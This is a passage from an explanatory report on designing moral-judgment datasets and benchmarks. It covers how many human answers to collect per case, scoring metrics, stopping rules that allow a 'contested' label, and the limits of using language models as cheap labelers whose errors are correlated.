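| Tweets about jobs, 5 options | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 options | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Accuracy identified the better model most reliably with one or two answers per case, except on the question with 12 options. With more answers per case, both simulated models' most common answers match people's more often, so the difference in their accuracy shrinks. If the total number of answers is fixed, the test also contains fewer cases. In one set of simulations with 2,500 answers, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one answer per case, but in only 41% with 100 answers on each of 25 cases.

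The best designs for total variation use very few cases. A budget of 1,000 answers with 120 per case covers about eight comments, and 250 answers with 240 per case cover a single tweet. One dilemma is not enough to judge a model's moral views. So few cases were enough in the simulations because the worse model was a generally distorted copy of the better one, so almost any case could reveal the difference. Real models may do well on questions about promises and badly on questions about family, and a test needs many cases to detect this.

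The simulated AI models gave as many answers per case as the people did, so part of the benefit of more answers came from measuring the models more precisely. A builder can query a real language model 100 times at very little cost, without paying 100 people to answer.

### Following raters from case to case

Both sets of simulations treat answers to different cases as unrelated. In practice, a strict rater may judge hundreds of cases strictly, so their answers provide less information than the same number of answers from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling whole raters, with all their answers, from real datasets.

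One dataset contained 350 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by the same 123 people. When the researchers ignored who gave which answer, measuring the distance between people's and models' answers worked best with 40 answers per conversation. When they accounted for who gave each answer, it worked best with 100, the most they tested, so the best number may be higher. In the toxicity data, where the same people judged all 20 comments in a batch, accounting for the raters raised the best number from 9 answers per comment to 20 and doubled the total number of answers needed from 500 to 1,000.

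When measuring accuracy, one answer per comment was still best for the toxicity data, but the total number of answers needed rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation followed the raters. For the chatbot conversations, 40 answers each worked best, whether or not the simulation followed the raters. This contradicts the 2025 simulations, in which one answer was best for data from the same project.

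The results may differ because the 2025 simulations drew answers from a fitted distribution, while the 2026 ones reused real answers. The difference doesn't contradict Dorner and Hardt's theorem, which assumes that each model gives one fixed verdict per case. In the simulations, a model's verdict was its most common sampled answer, so it became steadier with more answers.

### How the metric changes the answer

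In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) suggest, based on their simulations, collecting more cases to measure agreement with the majority and more answers per case to measure the range of opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also notes that the best allocation depends on the objective. This rule is a good starting point, but the number of answers needed also depends on the metric. With a suitable metric, one answer per case can show which of two models better predicts the spread of verdicts.

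One common metric is the absolute difference between the share of people a model predicts will say "wrong" and the share of raters who did. Suppose 60% of the population says "wrong" about a case. One model correctly predicts 60%, and another predicts 90%. The table gives each model's average score, where lower is better.

| Answers per case | Model predicting 60% | Model predicting 90% |
|---|---|---|
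| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

With one answer per case, the wrong prediction gets the better score. A single answer makes the observed share either 0% or 100%, so an extreme prediction is usually closer to it. Five answers per case fix the problem in this example, but not in every example. If 90% of people say "wrong", a model that predicts 100% has an average error of 0.10 with five answers per case, while a model that correctly predicts 90% has an average error of 0.12.

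Even a perfect prediction never averages zero, because the observed share varies by chance. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) gives an approximation for this minimum, which for a yes/no question is

√(2/π) × √(w(1 − w)/n),

where w is the true share and n is the number of answers. To halve it, a builder needs four times as many answers per case.

The Brier score avoids this difficulty. It averages the squared difference between the prediction and each answer, counting "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0. In the example, the correct prediction averages 0.24 and the other averages 0.33, however many answers each case has. Chance variation among the answers adds w(1 − w) to both scores, so it cancels out when the builder compares them. With about 30 cases like this one and one answer each, the builder would identify the better model 95% of the time. If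 cases are free, one answer per case is again the best use of the budget.

To learn how far a model's predictions are from the true shares, and not just which model is closer, a builder has to subtract the part of the score that comes from chance. On average, that part is half the rate at which two people answer the same case differently, so a second answer on some of the cases is enough to estimate it.

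*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) reports both kinds of metric for models that predict the spread of people's answers, and cautions that scoring individual answers doesn't remove sampling uncertainty. On Scruples, which is part of its test data, one change to the training method reduced the distance to the observed spread from 0.345 to 0.341 but didn't improve the Brier score. The difference is tiny, but it shows that a model can improve on one reasonable metric without improving on another.

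Metrics based on the majority label can even reverse a ranking of models. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained two models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, one on majority labels and the other on soft labels from 100 people. Their accuracy was similar, at 76.9% and 77.8%. The model trained on majority labels did better on a standard check of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, with an error of 0.036 against 0.098. But the model trained on soft labels did better when Kohli compared the predictions with how people's answers were actually split (0.136 against 0.226, where lower is better).

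The standard check of a model's confidence treats the majority verdict as certain. If 62% of people choose a verdict and the model gives it a probability of 62%, the check counts the model as underconfident. The check is therefore unsuitable for choosing between models whose probabilities are meant to show how divided people are.

### A moral test scored against the majority

If raters are right about 94% of the time, as estimated earlier, Machidon and colleagues' three answers on each of 500 ETHICS cases are about as useful for ranking models as 480 perfect labels. The same number of answers spread over 1,500 ETHICS cases, one per case, would have been worth about 1,160 perfect labels, but the researchers couldn't have measured how often people agreed with each other.

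Even 1,500 cases would be too few to rank the models in that test, whose scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Suppose two models give different verdicts on 10% of cases, and one is better by 0.6 points. To pick the better one 95% of the time, a builder would need about 9,700 answers with one per case, or about 23,500 with three per case. For models that close, reporting a tie would make more sense than paying for either test.

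The builder of a new test made from existing forum posts should collect one answer per post and divide the posts at random among many raters. If writers produce each case by hand and a case costs as much as 30 answers, then at p = 0.94, collecting three answers per case is about 16% more useful than collecting one.

### A moral test scored on the spread of verdicts

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests models on 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit with 51,776 human verdicts, or 32 per dilemma on average. For each dilemma, the researchers prompted each model once per human verdict, then took the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The best single models differed from people by 0.25 on average, and a panel of models by 0.22. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the panel's difference rose to about 0.30. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost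 every time, usually "acceptable".

With 32 human verdicts and 32 model answers, a perfect model would still differ from the human verdicts by about 0.10 on average on an evenly divided dilemma, so chance doesn't explain a difference of 0.30. Prompting the model many more times would lower that average to 0.07 at little cost. The commenters read the original posts while the models read rewritten versions, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

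A builder who can collect 12,000 answers could get 32 on each of 375 dilemmas, or one on each of 12,000. Single answers, scored with the Brier score, are better for finding out which model predicts people's verdicts better overall, because they cover far more kinds of dilemma. But one answer reveals almost nothing about how people split on a particular dilemma. To test whether a model predicts that people are divided over Dana's ten dollars, the builder has to ask dozens of people about that case.

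## Choosing which cases get more answers, and when a language model can supply them

Collecting the same number of answers for every case wastes money. A handful of answers can show that nearly everyone condemns theft from a blind beggar, while the case of Dana's ten dollars may need dozens. In *selective relabeling*, a dataset builder collects a few answers on every case, then uses them to decide which cases should get more.

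### Measuring doubt about a label

Collecting more answers for the cases where raters are most evenly split can produce worse labels in the long run than spreading the answers evenly. Sheng and colleagues found this with simulated raters whose accuracy was 0.6, though the strategy helped at first. Raters this noisy split about 60–40 even on a case with a clear right answer, so such cases kept getting more answers long after the majority answer was certain. Cases with three identical answers never got any more, although at this accuracy three identical answers are wrong 23% of the time.

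Sheng and colleagues instead measure how likely it is that the current majority is on the wrong side. Let w be the probability that the next rater says "wrong", and treat every value of w from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After a answers of "wrong" and b of "not wrong", Bayes' rule makes each value of w plausible in proportion to

w<sup>a</sup>(1 − w)<sup>b</sup>.

This is a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1. The doubt about the label is the share of the distribution on the minority's side of 0.5.

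| Answers so far | Minority's share | Doubt about the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0% | 6% |
| 2–1 | 33% | 31% |
| 6–4 | 40% | 27% |
| 60–40 | 40% | 2% |
| 600–400 | 40% | about one in ten billion |

The last three cases are equally divided, but only the 6–4 case would benefit much from another answer.

### Adding a model's doubt

A model trained on the labels collected so far is a second source of information about which cases are doubtful. Sheng and colleagues trained ten models, averaged their predicted probabilities for each case, and treated a case as more doubtful the closer its average was to 0.5. They then multiplied this measure of doubt by the one based on the labels alone and took the square root.

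Suppose Dana's case and a case about a borrowed bicycle both have two answers of "wrong" and one of "not wrong", so the doubt about each label is 0.31. The models were trained on many cases like Dana's and give "wrong" a probability of 0.9, so the model doubt is 0.1. For the bicycle case they give "wrong" a probability of 0.5, so the model doubt is 0.5, the highest possible. The combined scores are 0.18 for Dana's case and 0.40 for the bicycle case, so the bicycle case gets the next answers.

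In the experiments, every case started with three answers, and each strategy added two more at a time. The table shows the accuracy of decision trees trained on the results, averaged over 12 datasets and the whole course of data collection, with raters at p = 0.6.

| How the next case is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every case in turn | 73.7% |
| Doubt about the label | 76.4% |
| Doubt of the models | 78.8% |
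| Both combined | 79.5% |

Choosing cases by the models' uncertainty alone did worse than giving every case the same number of answers on two of the 12 datasets, while the combination did better on all 12. When the raters' accuracy was 0.8, using the models' uncertainty alone no longer gave better labels than treating all cases equally.

Relying on a model's confidence is also risky for moral data because the model may have learned a mistake that most raters share. It will then predict that mistake confidently, and the strategy will collect fewer extra answers for the labels that need checking. A builder can guard against this by collecting some of the extra answers on randomly chosen cases.

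Sheng and colleagues' strategies choose among cases that already have answers. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) presents a method that also considers cases nobody has labeled yet. It averages the model's prediction with the raters' answers, giving more weight to whichever has been more reliable, and requests the next answer where the result is least certain. If the model's confident prediction contradicts a case's only answer, the method will usually request an answer from a second rater. It gives lower priority to cases that many raters have already disagreed on.

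Goh and Mueller compared this method with one that only labeled new cases, using simulated raters and data from a robot's sensors. The method that allowed relabeling did at least as well at every noise level they tried, and they consider relabeling vital when more than 20% of answers are wrong. The two methods also chose new cases differently, so relabeling may not explain the whole advantage.

A threshold of 20% corresponds to a rater accuracy of 0.8. The everyday dilemmas with an estimated p of 0.77–0.81 are close to that value, while the clear-cut ETHICS cases, at about 0.94, are well above it. The sensor data had four possible labels and purely random errors, so the threshold is only a rough guide for moral verdicts.

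### 600 answers against 400

Sheng and colleagues use the 600–400 split as an example of a case that needs no more answers. If each rater is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5<sup>200</sup> to 1, or about 10<sup>35</sup> to 1. Their method treats the case as settled and the disagreement as rater error.

But 1,000 people may also split 600–400 on Dana's case because 60% of the population thinks she did wrong and 40% thinks she didn't. This explanation predicts the same answers as the first, so the enormous odds depend on assuming the first.

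The advice to stop collecting answers is still good. The 1,000 answers are enough to establish the population's majority verdict and to estimate the spread of verdicts to within about three percentage points. If the target is the correct verdict, another thousand answers from the same kind of people won't show whether the majority is right. But it would be a mistake to record the case as "wrong" and discard the other 400 answers.

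Asking some of the 1,000 people again would show how much of the split comes from people who waver.

### A stopping rule that can end in "contested"

Most rules for when to stop collecting answers can end only by assigning a label. Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, collect answers until the probability that a label is correct passes a threshold or the case reaches a maximum number of answers. They know each rater's accuracy from earlier work, so they calculate that probability with Bayes' rule after each answer. In simulations with raters who were 80–100% accurate, their rule needed 2.75 answers per case to match the error rate of a majority vote with five. The same budget covered about 50% more cases.

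This works well for photographs of drilling, which they also tested, but it can go badly wrong on a contested moral case. Suppose a builder assumes that every rater has an accuracy of 0.8 and stops at 95% confidence. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so collection stops when one side leads by three. If the population is split 60–40 and there is no maximum number of answers, one side will eventually get that lead by chance, after about eight answers on average. The rule then records that side's verdict with a supposed confidence of 98%, but in 23% of runs it is the minority's verdict. A maximum limits the number of answers, but the rule still records whichever verdict is ahead when the maximum is reached.

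A builder can avoid this by asking what share of the population would say "wrong", instead of assuming that one verdict is true and dissent is error. One version of such a rule calls a case contested if at least a quarter of people would give the minority's verdict. After each answer, the builder uses the Beta distribution to calculate the probability that w is above 0.75, below 0.25 or in between. Collection stops when one of these probabilities reaches 90%:

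- If w is probably above 0.75, the label is "wrong".
- If w is probably below 0.25, the label is "not wrong".
- If w is probably in between, the label is "contested", and the builder stores the counts.

If no probability has reached 90% after 20 answers, the case stays open.

For a case with n answers that are all "wrong", the probability that w is above 0.75 is

1 − 0.75<sup>n+1</sup>.

It reaches 92% at the eighth answer, so collection would usually stop there for a case like the theft from a blind beggar. Dana's case might have five answers of "wrong" and three of "not wrong" by then, which makes the probability that it is contested 82%, too low to stop. If the ninth rater says "not wrong", the count is 5–4 and the probability rises to 90.2%. Collection then stops, and the dataset records "contested, 5–4".

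The next table shows how often the rule gives each result when raters are a random sample of the population.

| Population's split | Verdict | Contested | Still open after 20 | Average answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 95% | under 1% | 5% | 11 |
| 90–10 | 76% | 1% | 23% | 13 |
| 75–25 | 18% | 26% | 56% | 16 |
| 60–40 | 2% | 73% | 25% | 13 |
| 50–50 | 1% | 86% | 13% | 12 |

The rule rarely misclassifies a divided population as united, or the reverse. It is less reliable for cases near a 75–25 split, but there the choice between "wrong" and "contested" depends on the threshold the builder chose, and another threshold would be just as defensible.

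At ten cents an answer, the rule costs $1.10 to $1.60 per case. That is too much for most training data, where one answer is often enough, but it may be reasonable for a test set or the few hundred training cases with the most doubtful labels. The builder should screen out careless raters first, because their random answers would leave many more clear cases unresolved.

Stopping early also exaggerates agreement, because collection often stops on a run of identical answers. If a case stops at 8–0 for "wrong", the mean of the Beta distribution, (a + 1)/(n + 2), gives 90%, which is a more sensible soft label than 100%.

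A builder who wants to measure the spread of verdicts on a contested case can buy more answers, but one who wants only the population's majority verdict may decide that determining it would cost too much. A contested case can still have a correct verdict, and if that is the target, a clearer description of the case or a few careful raters would help more than additional answers.

### Cheap labels from a language model

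Language models can judge cases very cheaply. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, collected about 3.1 million labels from GPT-3.5 for roughly $158. Models' judgments can also be close to people's on average. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes earlier research in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

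If model labels are cheap but less accurate, a builder has to decide how many good labels to give up for them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, set the price of a correct label at $1 and that of a label from a small language model at $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones, using reading and reasoning tasks that included questions about social situations. The best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

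| Budget | Best purchase |
|---|---|
| Up to $64 | only cheap labels |
| $256 to $512 | a mixture |
| $1,024 or more | only correct labels |

A small budget can't buy enough correct labels to train the larger model, so it needs cheap ones too. Once the model has trained on enough cheap labels, adding more improves it little, and correct labels become worth their price. With a budget of $257, the best mixture was about 90% cheap labels, and these took up roughly half the money. When the budget is large enough to train on correct labels alone, there is no reason to buy cheap ones.

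More capable models need fewer examples, so the budget at which it becomes best to buy only correct labels is lower for them. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after training on ten correctly labeled examples, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels helped it. Current models are much stronger, which suggests that a small set of carefully judged cases would help them more than a large set of labels from a weaker model.

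Moral data differ from these tasks because nobody sells correct labels. A builder can instead buy ten people's answers for a dollar. Their majority will almost certainly match the population's on a clear case, but it may not on a case that splits the population 60–40, so the supposedly good label is unreliable there.

### Errors that models share

A hundred answers per case from one model cost little to collect, but they mostly show how that model tends to answer, just as asking Priya ten times shows how Priya tends to judge. If a model always calls Dana's act acceptable, a hundred answers give the same information as one.

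Several different models provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters because they often make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two chatbot replies with 91–93% accuracy, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, any number of models would count as at most 1.8 independent raters. Across all six advanced models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would cause accurate models to be marked wrong on the same questions.

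The same three models did worse on a dataset about the safety of replies, which is closer to moral judgment. Their average accuracy was 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

Adding weaker models makes a panel more varied but not always more accurate. The advanced models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of five small open models. On the first dataset, combining all 11 models doubled the effective number of raters from 1.9 to 3.8, but their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety data, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

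Models agree with one another on moral cases more than people do. In Machidon and colleagues' test, pairs of models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, and pairs of people 88.1%. The difference was larger for the principles behind the verdicts, where the overlap was 0.69 for models and 0.42 for people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found a similar pattern in the values mentioned in explanations. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35%. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

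Models may also share errors because they rely on the same cues in a text. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) compared how 35 model configurations and five people judged whether passages contained moralizing language. The models seemed to rely heavily on surface cues, while people also caught subtle and implicit cases. If moral verdicts work the same way, models might miss a wrong that a story only implies, and adding more models would make the mistaken verdict look more certain.

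In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instructions as human raters for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and treated each output as a participant. Pooling different models could produce a spread of answers similar to people's, but the models had their own peculiar judgments and patterns of disagreement. A panel of models can therefore match the average amount of human disagreement while disagreeing on different cases than people do. The researchers conclude that models shouldn't simply replace human raters when the aim is to represent how people differ.

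If the target is a population's verdict, a model's answer is only a prediction of what people would say, because the model isn't a member of that population. The builder shouldn't count it as another vote.

### Asking a model in several wordings

Rewording a question can show whether a model's label depends on the exact wording. Barrie and colleagues had a model label up to 500 texts 30 times with the same instructions, then label them again with paraphrased instructions. They scored consistency from 0, meaning chance, to 1, and treated 0.8 as a rough sign of strong agreement. When the instructions stayed the same, labels were stable on most of the 12 tasks, which were mainly about politics and news. But even with mild paraphrases, scores fell below 0.8 on several tasks, including judging a tweet's stance and the tone of a news article.

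On one task, scores were low mainly because the model sometimes returned answers in the wrong format. The scores rose sharply once the researchers removed those answers. Builders should check for formatting errors before blaming the question or the model.

The main results come from GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but the test works with any model, and even a small sample of texts reproduced most of the patterns. A moral dataset builder could find fragile labels inexpensively by asking a model about each case in five or ten wordings and sending human raters the cases where its verdict changes.

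Barrie and colleagues stress that stable labels can still be wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors were no more correlated between judges with the same style of instructions than between judges with different styles. This suggests that new wordings do little to make a model's errors independent. If a model calls Dana's act acceptable in all ten wordings, the builder learns that the model's answer is stable, but people may still think she did wrong.

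### Correcting model answers with human ones

A better use of cheap answers is to let a model judge every case and people judge a random sample. In Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, the human answers serve as the gold standard and the model's answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. The basic correction is

corrected average = model's average on all cases + average of (human answer − model answer) on the sample.

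Suppose a model labels the act wrong in 70% of 10,000 cases. Each of 400 cases chosen at random from these is also judged by one person. In this sample, people judge the act wrong in 58% of cases, and the model labels it wrong in 69%. The model's rate is 11 percentage points too high, so subtracting 11 points from the original 70% gives a corrected figure of 59%.

The benefit depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. If the model differs from the human answer on 21% of the sampled cases, the corrected figure is as precise as one from about 490 human answers alone, which saves the builder about 90 answers. If the model's answers were unrelated to people's, this simple correction would make the estimate less precise than one from the human answers alone.

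Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, avoid this by reducing the model's weight on questions where it predicts badly, if necessary to zero. They also work out how to divide human answers among survey questions. If all questions matter equally and answers cost the same, the best number for each is proportional to

√A,

where A is the variance that remains after making the best use of the model's answers. If one question has four times as much remaining variance as another, it should get twice as many human answers.

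In tests on two large surveys, the method needed 10–11% fewer human answers to reach the same precision as surveying people alone with the same number of answers per question. Most of the saving came from moving human answers to the questions where the model was least useful. The model's answers deserved no weight on 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in the other. The model was often uninformative on polarised subjects such as vote choice and the war in Gaza, where it gave the same answer for nearly everyone. Contested moral cases probably resemble these questions, since models in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also tended to give a single verdict on the dilemmas that divided people most.

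Builders can reduce the number of human answers they need a little further by keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its preferred label. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three models label news sentences, online comments and protest reports, then corrected the results with human answers. Keeping the probabilities reduced the human answers needed by about 6–12% for the news sentences and 7–11% for the protest reports. For hate speech in the online comments, the task closest to moral judgment, the reduction ranged from zero to 6%, depending on the model.

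These methods correct averages, such as how often people condemn small dishonest gains. They don't show which of the model's 10,000 labels are wrong, so Dana's case keeps its original label unless it is in the sample. Wang and Li point out that the methods also can't correct mistakes that the human raters share.

### Finding the errors that models share

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all make. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 5.1% of sentence pairs, and a builder who sent only disputed pairs to people would have missed all of these errors. The errors weren't random, since about half came from wrongly labeling pairs as contradictions, which was the right answer for only 16.5% of pairs. A moral dataset could have a similar problem if, for example, models are too lenient whenever nobody gets hurt.

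To find such errors, people need to judge a random sample that includes cases on which every model agrees. Suppose the models are all wrong on 5% of cases. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 of these errors, but one human answer per case wouldn't identify them, because people make mistakes too. If five people judge each case and each is right 90% of the time, only two or three correct model labels would wrongly look like errors. If each is right 80% of the time, about 17 would, which is more than the number of real errors. The builder can then apply the stopping rule to the cases where the human and model labels differ, which would separate many of the model errors from contested cases.

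At ten cents an answer, five answers on each of 300 cases cost $150. The builder should then sort the errors by kind of case and by direction, since a 5% error rate could mean occasional slips everywhere or a consistent mistake about one subject. A random sample of 300 will miss most rare kinds of case, so important subjects, such as reporting a friend's crime, need their own samples. The sample also shows how strongly the models' errors are correlated and whether a more elaborate voting method is worth using. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested a procedure that chose among four voting methods using 100 human-labeled examples. The procedure chose an ordinary majority vote on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy.

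Human answers are especially important in test data. If the labels come from models similar to the one being tested, shared errors count as correct answers and raise its score. Kohli cites a proof that when the judging model is no more capable than the tested one, no statistical correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

The human sample must also contain the raters' own judgments. Raters who paste in a chatbot's verdicts would repeat the errors the sample is meant to reveal, and the models would look more accurate than they are. It therefore makes sense to recruit these raters from the most reliable source available, even if each answer costs more.
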